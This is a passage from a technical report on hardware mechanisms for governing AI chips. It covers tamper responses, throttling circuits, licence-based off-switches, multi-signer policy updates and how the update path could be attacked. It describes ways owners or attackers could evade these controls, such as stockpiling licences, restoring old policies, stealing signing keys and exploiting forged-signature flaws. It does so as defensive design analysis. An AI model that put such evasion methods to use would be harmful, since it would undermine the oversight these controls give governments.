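- Erase it ("zeroize"), which can include both its keys and the customer's design.

According to Microchip's *Tamper Response*, customers can also connect their own detectors to the pins and use them to trigger any of the four.

Suppose a governor has programmed the logic to reset the chip after a mesh alarm. An update could make the chip erase itself instead, or respond only if a clock glitch occurs at the same time. It couldn't add a fifth response to the existing four, and it could use an outside detector only if someone had connected one.

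An attacker who could reprogram the logic could leave all the detectors working but never request a response. Microchip treats a few faults as fatal, including an uncorrectable error in the system controller's memory. These force a reset whatever the customer's logic does, after giving it at least 10 microseconds to clean up. A broken mesh isn't one of these faults, so the response to it is optional. That suits a customer who wants to protect a product, but when the customer is the likely attacker, the chip would need a fixed connection that triggers a response when the mesh breaks.

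PolarFire can also check at start-up whether its programmed contents have changed since they were last loaded. Microchip's *Power-On Reset Digest Check* explains that a failed check sends a warning to the programmable logic. If that logic has been changed, the altered circuit might not respond to the warning. The check also might not detect a malicious design that an attacker loaded through the normal procedure.

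### A throttle with adjustable levels

Even when a chip's response is fixed, its strength can be adjustable. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents four circuit designs that slow an AI chip by restricting its on-chip memory. Three act on the L2 cache, which the whole chip shares: one reduces its usable size, one delays requests to it, and one limits how often it can reply. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside each computing block. A control signal sets how severe the restriction is.

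In tests of the circuits on a simulated Nvidia A100 running language models, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by 80% but barely affected the writing of answers. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the writing of answers by 80% and the reading of prompts by only 3%. The largest of the four circuits would need 10,680 flip-flops (each of which stores one bit), which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

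The level changes in one clock cycle, and performance settles within 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, that is about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds that Ma and colleagues give.

If training slowed by the same 80%, the example company's 29-day run would take about 145 days, but the tests didn't cover training. Ordinary software can't reach the control signal, so the owner couldn't restore full speed from the operating system. An attacker who captured the signal could restore full speed but couldn't make the circuits do anything else. The governor would have the same limit, so it couldn't use these circuits to slow the links between chips if that turned out to be a better way to restrict large training runs.

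### Rules in memory and rules in circuits

Cotret, Gogniat and Sepúlveda Flórez (2016), in *Protection of heterogeneous architectures on FPGAs*, built hardware firewalls whose rules can change while the chip is running. A firewall sits between each component and the bus, the shared connection that carries data between components. It looks up the address a component requests, then checks whether the component may read or write there and whether the data has the right format.

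The permissions for each address range fit in one 32-bit word, so changing a rule takes a single write in one clock cycle. The full procedure takes longer:

1. A firewall detects a forbidden request and blocks traffic (1 cycle).
2. It interrupts a separate update processor (2 cycles).
3. The processor works out the new rule (148 cycles in the basic version).
4. It writes the rule (1 cycle for each rule changed).
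5. The firewall lets traffic resume (1 cycle).

Changing one rule takes 153 cycles, or about 1.5 microseconds at 100 MHz. The firewall holds any request that arrives during the update and checks it against the new rule. A policy update on an AI chip would need a similar pause, or work could run unchecked during the change.

The test system was a Xilinx Virtex-6 FPGA with two small processors, an image-processing circuit and an external memory. The firewalls increased its logic area by 34%, mostly because of the encryption circuit for the external memory. Making the rules updatable added less than 2% to that. The firewalls slowed three test programs by 4% to 18%.

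The update procedure can change the permissions for an address range, but not the range itself. The firewalls can't detect what happens inside a processor or its cache, because that activity never reaches the bus. The designers also assumed that nobody could physically attack the FPGA, which is a poor assumption when the owner is the adversary.

*DiSPEL* (Paria and Bhunia, 2023) turns the rules into circuits instead. A designer writes each rule as a condition, a time or operating mode, and an action. One example rule blocks the processor from writing to a protected range of memory addresses while the chip is in user mode. The tool translates this rule into a circuit that sits between the components and the bus and changes the forbidden data to zero.

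A training rule could have the same form: if the count passes 10^26 at any time, halt. But after manufacture, nobody can change that number unless the designer put it in a register or put the entire rule in programmable logic. DiSPEL can also drop rules before manufacture. If the circuits exceed the designer's limits on area, delay or power, it removes the lowest-ranked 10% of the rules and tries again until the rest fit. On a chip with fixed circuits, no update could restore the removed rules.

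Paria and Bhunia tested DiSPEL on an open-source chip design from MIT, using simulation and formal verification. They estimated its chip area and power use for a 250-nanometre manufacturing process, far coarser than those used for AI chips. A central module with 30 rules took up about 0.12 square millimetres and used 11.3 milliwatts. Adding rules to individual components increased their area by at most 7%. Power draw rose by 11% to 35% in four of the five components, though Paria and Bhunia call the overheads minimal.

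### Measuring how patchable a circuit is

Designers who want to repair hardware later have to decide in advance which signals a patch can reach. *Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to compare the options. A hardware patch has to detect a problem and then override a signal to correct it. To make the override possible, the designer replaces a wire with a switch that can pass on either the original signal or one from the patch.

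Each bit gets a controllability score from 0 (the patch can't set it) to 1 (the patch can set it to either value). The scores then carry through the circuit. Suppose an OR gate has inputs with scores a and b. The patch controls the output if it controls both inputs, or if it controls one and the other happens to be 0, which Liu and colleagues assume is true half the time. The output's score is therefore

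a × b + ½ × [a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)] = (a + b) ÷ 2.

If the patch fully controls one input and has no control over the other, the output scores 0.5. Observability works the same way.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to a register-locking circuit from the 2021 Hack@DAC hardware security competition. They considered four possible weaknesses: poor control over who can write to the registers, a lock that attackers can change, secrets left in memory when debugging starts, and unsafe default settings.

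| Signals the patch can override directly | Bits | Average score | Weaknesses it could patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three control signals | 3 | 0.2 | 1 of 4 |
| The protected registers themselves | 192 | 0.4 | 3 of 4 |
| All the circuit's inputs | 110 | 0.9 | 3 of 4 |
| All its inputs and outputs | 254 | 0.9 | 3 of 4 |
| Everything except its outputs | 319 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 |

Overriding the inputs needs 65% fewer bits than the most thorough option, but it can't fully repair unsafe defaults. Direct access to the registers needs more bits than overriding the inputs and can't repair a faulty lock. The scores are theoretical, since Liu and colleagues didn't build the patches, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a patch could fix a particular bug.

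A switch that lets the governor repair a lock could also let an attacker open it. Liu and colleagues point out that blocking a write requires setting the lock bit to 1, never to 0. They raise this as a way to refine the score, but it also suggests a safer design. If the patch could only close the lock, an attacker who took control of the patch could block legitimate changes but couldn't gain access to a locked register.

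### What an update cannot add

An update can change how a chip's monitoring logic interprets the signals it already receives, but it can't add a sensor or data path. Suppose a governor decides that no more than 10,000 chips may train a model together, but the chips in use record only their power draw. An update could install a classifier that recognises the dip in power when training changes a model's weights. Each chip could then probably detect whether it was training, but it couldn't identify the other chips involved. A single run on 100,000 chips might produce much the same power readings as ten separate runs on 10,000 chips each.

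The governor could compare the timing of the dips, since chips that train one model together should dip at about the same time. But dips from separate runs could also coincide, and an owner might disguise the pattern. The rule requires information about network traffic, and what an update could do depends on the existing hardware.

| Hardware on the chip | What an update could enforce |
|---|---|
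| Power sensor only | A limit based on whether each chip appears to be training |
| Power sensor and traffic counters | A limit on how much data each chip exchanges |
| Interlock on all the chip's connections | A limit on which chips, and how many, can exchange data |

Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts traffic over its NVLink and PCIe connections. An update could use those counts, but only if the protected component can read them reliably. An update could also turn programmable logic into a new traffic counter, but the traffic, or a signal about it, would still have to reach that part of the chip.

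A sensor's speed can impose a similar limit. If the hardware averages the power draw over one second, no new classifier can recover the shape of a dip that lasted a few milliseconds.

The remaining options are to add hardware, such as a network card with an interlock, or to wait for new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that the full flexHEG mechanisms will appear mainly in new chips, while older ones continue operating for years with limited guarantees or none. Designers could prepare for unknown future rules by exposing more signals than the current policy needs. Traffic counters seem worth including even if the first policy uses only power readings. However, each extra signal could reveal more about the owner's work, and each extra override gives an attacker another target.

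### Fixed hardware with changing licences

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids updates to the enforcement hardware altogether. It would spread thousands of small security blocks through each chip, and the governor would control the chip by issuing or withholding licences. The process for each block is as follows:

1. The block's usage allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the owner.
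3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. Even after 3.6×10^13 licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10^-25. To run the chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

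The key used to check signatures is in read-only memory, so nobody can replace it. The design doesn't store the key in fuses because someone might program them wrongly, by accident or on purpose. The software that carries messages to and from the blocks needs no special trust, because an attacker who rewrote it could stop licences from arriving but couldn't forge one or increase an allowance.

Nobody can repair a flaw in these blocks after manufacture either, so the design relies on making the blocks different from one another. Some could replace the random number with a counter stored in antifuses, which would need about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Others could use a different kind of encryption, in case quantum computers break the main one.

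A third kind could use no encryption. Each block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. For each licence, the block would choose 50 of those bits at random, and the licence would have to reveal them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. With a delay of one second per attempt, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

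These variants reduce the risk that one flaw unlocks the whole chip, but designers have to think of them in advance. If someone steals the signing key, the governor can't install a new one in the blocks. The proposal therefore suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

In the example, licences worth 10^21 operations per chip would let the 100,000 chips do 10^26 operations in total. When the governor cuts the cap, new licences could be worth 3×10^20 operations each, which would last just under nine days. No chip needs an update, but any allowance the owner already has remains valid until the chip uses it or loses power.

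Smaller licences don't enforce quite the same rule, however, because the original rule limits a single training run, while the allowance covers everything the chip does. After nine days the company would request another licence, and the governor would have to decide whether it was for a new job or for more of the same run. The blocks couldn't distinguish between the two, so the governor would need inspections or some other monitoring system.

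| Change the governor wants | Guarantee processor with updatable firmware | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one company's chips | Change the policy on those chips | Stop issuing licences to them |
| Reduce the chips' total use | Change a number | Issue smaller licences |
| Lower the cap on a single training run | Change a number, if the chips can count operations across a run | Check each run by other means before renewing a licence |
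| Allow chatbots but forbid training | Install a suitable classifier | Not possible on the chip |
| Repair a flaw in the checking logic | Install new firmware, if the flaw is in the code | Rely on the other kinds of block |

The proposal leaves licences for particular models or approved workloads to future work. Such licences would also need new hardware, because the blocks would have to identify the model or workload being licensed.

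The authoriser would also have to sign many licences. If each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, the example cluster would need 200 million a day, or about 2,300 a second. Each chip would send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers per round, or about 1 GB for the cluster. According to the proposal, operators of isolated data centres might worry about secrets leaving with that data.

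Ansari finds that the two approaches also fail differently under physical attack. The security blocks are spread across the chip without a single protective boundary, but an attacker has to defeat many of them. The guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure.

A chip could include both a guarantee processor and fixed blocks. The processor would apply detailed rules that the governor could update, and the fixed blocks would still require licences. If an attacker installed a cap of 10^28, the chips would stop when their current allowances ran out, provided the governor had noticed the change and refused to renew them.

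## How a policy change is approved and reaches the chips

Suppose the chips in the example run version 7 of a policy, with a cap of 10^26 operations, and the governor wants version 8 to cut the cap to 3×10^25. Nobody appears to have taken a change like this from proposal to enforcement on AI chips, and Ansari found no prototype of a licence that several governments have to approve. Pieced together from the published designs, the sequence would be roughly as follows:

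1. The governor drafts version 8 and publishes it, with the date on which it takes effect.
2. The signers and outside experts review it and test it on a few chips.
3. Each signer who approves signs a hash of the finished file.
4. The governor releases the file with its signatures, and the owner downloads it or carries it to the site.
5. On each chip, the guarantee processor checks the signatures and confirms that the version number is higher than the one in its secure memory.
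6. The chip installs version 8 and switches to the new cap on the stated date. It also raises its stored version number so that version 7 can't return.
7. The chip signs an attestation that names its policy, and outsiders compare this with the published file.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on his original requirements, Dalrymple (2025) wants policies to be public so that no authority has a secret way to shut down an owner's work. A policy could still include some confidential data, such as material for security evaluations. He also suggests that updates might arrive as often as every ten minutes, so that the chips could respond to an AI emergency. Ten minutes would be too short to publish and review a policy, but signers could review an emergency policy in advance and activate it later with a short signed message. Such frequent updates hardly matter for a training cap, because the example cluster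 does only 2.4×10^22 operations in ten minutes.

The common start date matters because owners will install the update at different times. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a state could secretly wait until its rivals have updated, leaving it the only one able to break the new rules. A common start date protects owners who install early from those who install late, but not from an owner who never installs.

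### Counting signatures

A phone needs only one valid signature, the manufacturer's, to accept new firmware. The flexHEG design instead uses k-of-n approval, which requires valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also proposes that chips reject any update without agreement from several countries, to make it harder for a single government to misuse the chips.

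Petrie and Aarne give the check in pseudocode. The guarantee processor does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the signatures one at a time and skips any from a party that isn't on its list or that it has already counted.
3. It uses the party's public key to test whether the signature matches the hash.
4. It accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

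Every signature covers the same hash, so changing one digit of the cap would invalidate all of them. The pseudocode doesn't check the version number, so rollback protection has to check it separately. The pseudocode also identifies parties by name, so if one key were listed under two names, its holder would count twice.

Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. Dalrymple wants the chips to include hardware for such signatures from the start, since owners might need it before the chips wear out.

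### How many signatures to require

A higher k makes updates harder to forge but easier to block. Suppose there are five signers. Over the life of the chips, each key has a 5% chance of theft, and each signer has a 10% chance of refusing any given update that ought to pass. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

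A sound update fails at k=3 if at least three signers refuse, and the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.9%.

The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that the signers are independent. They show what happens if three of the five are allies who vote together and share security arrangements, so a thief gets all three of their keys or none.

| Signatures required | Forgery, independent signers | Sound update blocked, independent signers | Forgery, three allies | Sound update blocked, three allies |
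|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 0.01% | 27% |

k=3 looks like a sensible choice if the signers are independent, but forgery becomes about 43 times as likely if three of them are allies. The allies also don't need to steal anything, because they can approve whatever they like without the other two. With such an alliance, raising k to 4 cuts the risk of forgery to a tenth and barely increases the risk of a blocked update. At k=5, the alliance makes blocking less likely than it would be with independent signers, because three separate chances of refusal become one.

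Allies can also block updates together. A group can stop an update if it controls at least n − k + 1 signatures, which is three at k=3 and two at k=4. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one too few: if two of five signers refuse, three remain, and that is enough at k=3.)

The percentages for theft and refusal are invented, and the two risks aren't quite comparable. An attacker needs only one forged update to succeed, whereas the governor can revise a blocked update and try again. But every update risks refusal, and over 20 updates at k=3, independent signers would have about a 16% chance of blocking at least one. A signer might also fail to answer. Ansari lists this among the open questions, along with how to manage the keys and how much delay the approvals would add.

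Aarne and Petrie's simplest design nevertheless requires unanimous approval by a small group, because they expect major states to insist on a veto. The drawback is that the rules become stricter only when the signer least worried about a risk agrees.

### Different thresholds and changes to the signers

The value of k can depend on the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest making approval easier for updates that change a number within a set range. They would also let an update change the list of signers or the thresholds themselves.

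A low signature threshold for one kind of change can defeat a higher threshold for another. Suppose new firmware needs three signatures and a new list of signers needs all five. The code that counts the signatures is part of the firmware, so three signers could install firmware that lets three signers change the list. Replacing the firmware, or at least the part that checks signatures, must therefore require at least as many signatures as any other change on the chip.

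Dalrymple wants the signers to be replaceable so that a scheme can begin with one government or a small group and add others without new hardware. The first firmware might accept the manufacturer's signature alone. An update signed by the manufacturer could then name five signers and require signatures from four of them, after which the manufacturer's signature alone would no longer be enough.

Requiring all five signatures would be risky here, because if one signer lost its key, the other four could never replace it. If each signer had a 2% chance of losing its key, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would. With a threshold of four, the remaining signers could replace the lost key. A mistake in a new signer's public key would have the same effect as a lost key, so an update that adds a signer should include a test signature made with the new key.

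Dalrymple's idea that a policy could permanently restrict later ones is fairly easy to apply to a numerical limit. For example, the chip could store 10^24 operations as the minimum cap and reject any policy that sets a lower one.

### When a new policy counts as tighter

A governor might want to approve stricter policies with fewer signatures, since a stricter policy shouldn't help an owner escape. The chip would then have to recognise one. A new policy is a tightening if it permits a subset of what the old one permitted:

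jobs permitted by version 8 ⊆ jobs permitted by version 7.

For a cap, the chip only needs to compare two numbers. Version 7 permits every run that version 8 permits. Both permit a run of 2×10^25 operations, for example, but only version 7 permits a run of 5×10^25.

If the policy contains several numbers, the chip has to compare each one in the right direction, since a lower cap is tighter but so is a longer delay for outside data. Some changes are neither tighter nor looser overall. For example, if version 8 cut the cap but raised the number of chips allowed in one run from 10,000 to 20,000, it would permit a run of 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, which version 7 forbade.

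When the policy is arbitrary code, no general method can decide whether the new version is a tightening. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The following argument shows why it applies here:

1. Suppose someone had a checker that always correctly identified a tightening.
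2. Choose a job that version 7 forbids, and any program Q.
3. Write a version 8 that treats all other jobs exactly as version 7 does. When it receives the chosen job, it runs Q and permits the job if Q finishes.
4. If Q never finishes, version 8 permits the same jobs as version 7 and so counts as a tightening. If Q does finish, version 8 permits an extra job and isn't a tightening.
5. The checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

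A real guarantee processor has limited memory and would presumably stop after a certain time, so the problem is solvable in principle. But testing every possible input would be infeasible, since a one-kilobyte description of a job has about 2^8,000 possible values.

Petrie and Aarne cite Rice's theorem for a different problem, predicting what a job's code will do. They point out that a chip can avoid this by recording the operations the job actually performs. A record of past jobs doesn't help compare two policies, because the comparison has to cover every job that anyone might run later.

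Easier approval for tightening therefore works only if updates have a restricted format. The simplest is a parameter file that specifies, for each number, which direction counts as tightening. Another is a format that can only add filters. The chip would keep the old filter and run the new one beside it, and a job would have to pass both. As long as the new code couldn't interfere with the old filter, the update couldn't allow anything that the old filter blocked. But the filters would accumulate, and removing one would count as loosening, so it would need the stricter approval.

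Tightening a cap can also do a lot of damage. A cap of zero counts as a tightening, and so does the mistyped cap of 3×10^15 operations, which a single chip would exceed in seconds. If two of the five signatures were enough for a tightening, a thief would have a 2.3% chance of being able to stop the whole cluster. The format should therefore have a lower limit, such as 10^25 operations, below which a new cap needs full approval.

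### Making owners install the update

The company in the example has an obvious reason to ignore version 8, because version 7 lets it train larger models. Signature checks only stop a chip from accepting the wrong update, so the company can still ignore version 8.

Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if the chips only have to prove what they did. Each attestation identifies the policy behind it, so the governor could reject one based on version 7. But if the chips have to enforce the new cap, the old version must stop working.

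Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates also tend to loosen the rules, because owners install only the updates that give them more options. They can imagine this being useful after a major AI accident, when the first policy could be very strict and later versions could permit more types of work as evidence accumulated that the work was safe. However, nobody could make owners install a fix for a security flaw.

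For compulsory updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each policy version a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and three months once the firmware is stable. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative in which the chip needs regular licences, each stating the lowest policy version it works with. After the cut, the governor would issue only licences that required version 8. A chip still running version 7 could use its current licence but not the next one.

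The length of the licence limits how much work the owner can do under the old policy. With a seven-day licence issued just before the change, the limit for the example cluster is

604,800 seconds × 4×10^19 = 2.4×10^25 operations.

| Length of licence | Work possible under the old cap | Licences per day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.4×10^22 operations | 14.4 million |
| 1 day | 3.5×10^24 | 100,000 |
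| 7 days | 2.4×10^25 | About 14,300 |
| 30 days | 1.0×10^26 | About 3,300 |
| 90 days | 3.1×10^26 | About 1,100 |

With a 90-day licence, the company could complete three full runs under the old cap. With a seven-day licence, a run that began after the change couldn't reach the new cap before the licence expired, and the same is true of any licence up to about 8.7 days long.

Shorter licences make the cluster more dependent on the governor. If the licensing office were down for ten days, every chip with a seven-day licence would stop. Renewing licences halfway through their term would leave a margin of at least three and a half days without giving the company more than seven days under the old policy.

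Licensing each chip separately would also require a burdensome number of signatures. The flexHEG memo of August 2024 suggests periodic broadcasts instead. A single signed message with an expiry date and a minimum version could renew all 100,000 chips, but the governor couldn't use it to cut off 50 stolen ones.

None of this works on a chip that doesn't yet require licences, because its owner can refuse the update that introduces them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that governments could compel owners to install that first update. If that isn't possible, governments could make the update a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Petrie estimates that a working demonstration of such firmware would take about three months to develop and a more robust version about six.

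### When the signers can't agree

Expiry dates create a new problem, because every chip will stop if version 7 expires before the signers agree on version 8. A signer could exploit the deadline to demand concessions from the others.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the signers, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current version. With five independent signers, requiring three signatures would leave a 0.9% chance that an extension is blocked, and requiring only one would make a shutdown very unlikely. The drawback of a low threshold is that all five signers could approve version 8 in public, and then one could secretly extend version 7 for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that version 8 existed.

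Licences have the same weakness. If a licence needs only one signature, a signer friendly to the owner could keep issuing licences that accept version 7. A licence has to require more signatures than the owner's allies can supply, though this also makes it easier for the other signers to withhold licences.

Another remedy would be to store each signer's private key in a separate guarantee processor. The processor would put a serial number on everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting extensions or updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

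Disagreements would also be less dangerous if chips could fall back on the permanent minimal rules suggested in the 2024 interim report. But Aarne and Petrie think these rules would be very hard to build into early versions, and Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a flaw in them without the owners' cooperation.

### What the licence contains

Petrie designed a licence simple enough to add to existing chips through firmware. It contains an allowance, the identity number of one chip (its device ID) and a licence number. Adding the minimum version and an expiry date gives the following checks:

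| Part of the licence | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | It matches the chip's own | Using one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence number | It is higher than any the chip has used | Using the same licence twice |
| Allowance | It is a plausible number and not negative | Corrupting the usage counter |
| Expiry date | It hasn't passed | Saving licences for later |
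| Minimum version | The installed policy is at least this new | Keeping an old policy |
| Signatures | Enough of them are valid | Forging a licence |

The licence number has to be strictly higher than the last one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that rejects only lower numbers, which would let the owner keep reusing the latest licence.

The chip needs to store the last number in non-volatile memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence uses one fuse, even weekly licences for five years would need 260. The chip should also record the number before it adds the allowance, as in Petrie's design. If the power is cut between the two steps, the owner loses a licence, whereas the opposite order might let them use the same licence twice.

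Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to enable or disable the chip. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 8.2 days on a chip running at 1,410 MHz. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence that specifies the model, the policy, a budget and a period of validity. The budget must be in a unit the hardware can count, such as operations, running time or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes).

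In Petrie's design, a chip loses any unused allowance when it loses power. The method of counting operations across a cluster switches every chip off and on before each new job, so the example company would need 100,000 fresh licences each time, unless a component that stays powered kept the allowance. Licences that depend only on the date would avoid this problem.

### Measuring time

An owner can stockpile allowances that have no expiry date. If the company collected 52 weekly licences for each chip and left the chips idle, it could later run them for a year without the governor's permission. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chips attest that they have used the old ones. Petrie and Aarne likewise suggest usage reports if the chip measures time by counting its own cycles.

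An expiry date prevents this stockpiling but needs a clock that keeps running when the chip is off and that the owner can't adjust. The flexHEG memo proposes placing the clock behind the same tamper protection as the rest of the system. A clock that ran 10% slow would extend a seven-day licence to only 7.8 days, but an owner who could stop the clock or set it back could keep the licence valid indefinitely.

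Each new licence could carry its date of issue, and the chip could move its clock forward to that date if the clock was behind. That would correct a slow clock at every renewal, but it wouldn't help if the owner stopped the clock and never requested another licence. To detect this, the chip could compare its clock with its cycle counter, since a clock that has advanced one day during a week of continuous work must be wrong. Authenticated satellite signals could also provide the time, but receiving them requires an antenna, and an owner could record a signal and replay it later.

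If the clock's battery fails, the chip can't rely on any date. It could then ask the governor to sign a new random number, as the embedded off-switch does. Petrie suggests the same method for chips that lack secure memory for licence numbers.

### Sites without an internet connection

Some operators keep their most valuable models on machines with no outside connection. Licences and updates can still reach these machines, because the chips check the files' signatures regardless of how the files arrived. Petrie suggests that the operator could collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. Even if each licence took up 10 kilobytes, a set for the whole example cluster would be 1 GB, small enough to carry in on a memory stick.

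Daily or hourly licences would make this tedious. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. Licences could then enter automatically, and no secrets could leave by the same route. Dalrymple requires this one-way flow because he wants dangerous AI systems to have no channel to the outside world.

Numbered licences with dates work well through a data diode because the chip doesn't have to reply. Licences based on the chip's random number don't work well because someone has to carry the number out. Attestation has the same problem, so the operator would have to bring out the signed reports or admit an inspector.

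### Proving which policy is running

An attestation is useful only if outsiders know it is recent. The governor can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with its version number and a hash of its policy. If the hash matches that of the published file, the chip has the right policy installed.

The report should also include the oldest version the chip would still accept, as Petrie proposes. Otherwise the company could install version 8, get the attestation and then go back to version 7.

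Anyone can prove that a signer approved version 8 by producing the signature, but it is harder to prove that no other policy exists, such as a secret version 9. Petrie and Aarne think that showing the signer never approved one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signer's key.

An owner might also claim that the chips without attestations were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the governor could verifiably refuse licences to the missing chips, which would reassure the other parties if the loss was genuine. If the owner had hidden the chips in a secret data centre, they would stop working when their current licences ran out.

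### Runs already past the new cap

A new cap can take effect during a run. By day 15, the run in the example has used 5.2×10^25 operations. If version 8 only compares the total with the new cap, the chips will halt the run immediately.

If installing version 8 restarts the chips and clears their logs, the company could benefit instead, unless the audit or delay for outside data stops it from reloading the half-trained model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data leaving a cluster could carry a signed certificate stating its operation count. The chips could use it to restore the count after the update.

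After a halt, the company still has a model trained with 73% more operations than the new cap allows, and the governor has to decide whether anyone may use it. Destroying the model would waste 15 days of work by 100,000 chips, even though the run was within the rules when it began.

The governor could let existing runs finish under the old cap, but this would give the company a reason to start new runs before the change. If the governor published version 8 thirty days before it took effect, the company could start and finish a 29-day run in that time. Limiting the exemption to runs that began before publication would help, provided the chips kept a reliable record of when each run started. Even so, the company could begin a few small runs every month and keep them in reserve in case the cap fell. The exemption would therefore need a deadline. The run in the example needs another 14 days to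 reach 10^26 operations, so a deadline two weeks after the change would give it enough time.

Without an exemption, the run's final size would depend on the company's licences. If the company held seven-day licences and refused to install version 8, its run could grow from 5.2×10^25 to 7.6×10^25 operations before the chips stopped. A run already past day 22 could finish.

It might be fairest to pause the run, store the model in encrypted form and consider the case individually. The signers could then approve an exception that named the run and let it continue to 10^26 operations. Because the exception would permit something version 8 forbids, it would count as a loosening and need the full number of signatures.

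## How attackers could exploit the update path

An attacker who wants to remove the restrictions on all 100,000 chips in the example can break into the enclosures one at a time or get the chips to accept a policy that imposes no restrictions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies' most valuable models, compares the strongest attackers to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could spend at most $10,000 per chip if they had to open every enclosure, but could spend the whole budget on stealing the signing keys and would have to succeed only once.

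Ordinary computing offers several examples of such failures, but its risk ratings can understate the danger to governed chips. Many firmware attacks need administrator or physical access to the machine, which makes them less dangerous to an ordinary company, but the owner of a governed chip, who may be the attacker, has both.

| Failure | Property that fails | Main defence | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
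| Stolen signing keys | Only the named signers can approve a policy | Signing devices that never release a key, and more than one signer | Nobody notices the theft, or nobody can replace the key |
| Flawed or skipped signature check | The chip runs only approved code | Well-tested cryptography and repeated checks | The flaw is in code that nobody can change |
| Old version restored | The chip never goes back to an earlier policy | A version number in secure memory | The owner withholds the update that would raise the number |
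| Approved update with a hidden flaw | The code does what its signers think it does | Independent review and a gradual release | Only the attacker knows what triggers the flaw |
| False readings | The policy receives true information | Protected sensors and independent sources | No update can repair the sensor |
| Captured approval rule | The present signers control later updates | The strictest approval for any change of signers | The governor loses control of the chips permanently |

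### Stolen keys

A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. The usual defence against key theft is a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing its key. An intruder might still get the module to sign a file, so the signer also needs a reliable record of everything the module has signed.

Firmware makers have often been much less careful. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes companies that stored private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords. In 2023, thieves leaked the private keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products from the computer maker MSI, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a PC runs, and no update can replace the leaked keys because each machine has a hash of the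 trusted key in permanent fuses.

Intel told ServeTheHome that computer manufacturers generate these keys themselves and that the leak didn't include Intel's own keys. An AI chip designer could have the same problem if it let each server maker choose a key for the guarantee processor, because the policy would be only as secure as the most careless maker's key.

Putting the trusted key in fuses stops an attacker from replacing it, but it also stops the governor from replacing it after a theft. One compromise is to put the hashes of several keys in fuses during manufacture and keep most of those keys offline. After a theft, the governor could use a reserve key to sign an order that retires the stolen key by blowing another fuse. The chip would eventually run out of keys, and an owner who liked the policies signed with the stolen key could refuse to install the order.

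It also helps to use separate keys for updates and attestation. If fixed circuits computed the hash of the policy and signed the report, a thief with only the update keys could install a cap of 10^28 operations, but the chip would still report a policy that nobody had published. That would expose a covert adversary but wouldn't stop an owner who had openly left the agreement.

### Signature checks that accept forgeries

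An attacker can install their own update without stealing the signing key if the chip accepts forged signatures. AMD protected its processors' microcode (the built-in code that controls how they carry out instructions) with an example key from a public standard. This flaw, disclosed in 2025, let Google researchers forge updates for five generations of server chips, Zen 1 to Zen 5. The full repair requires new start-up firmware from each computer manufacturer.

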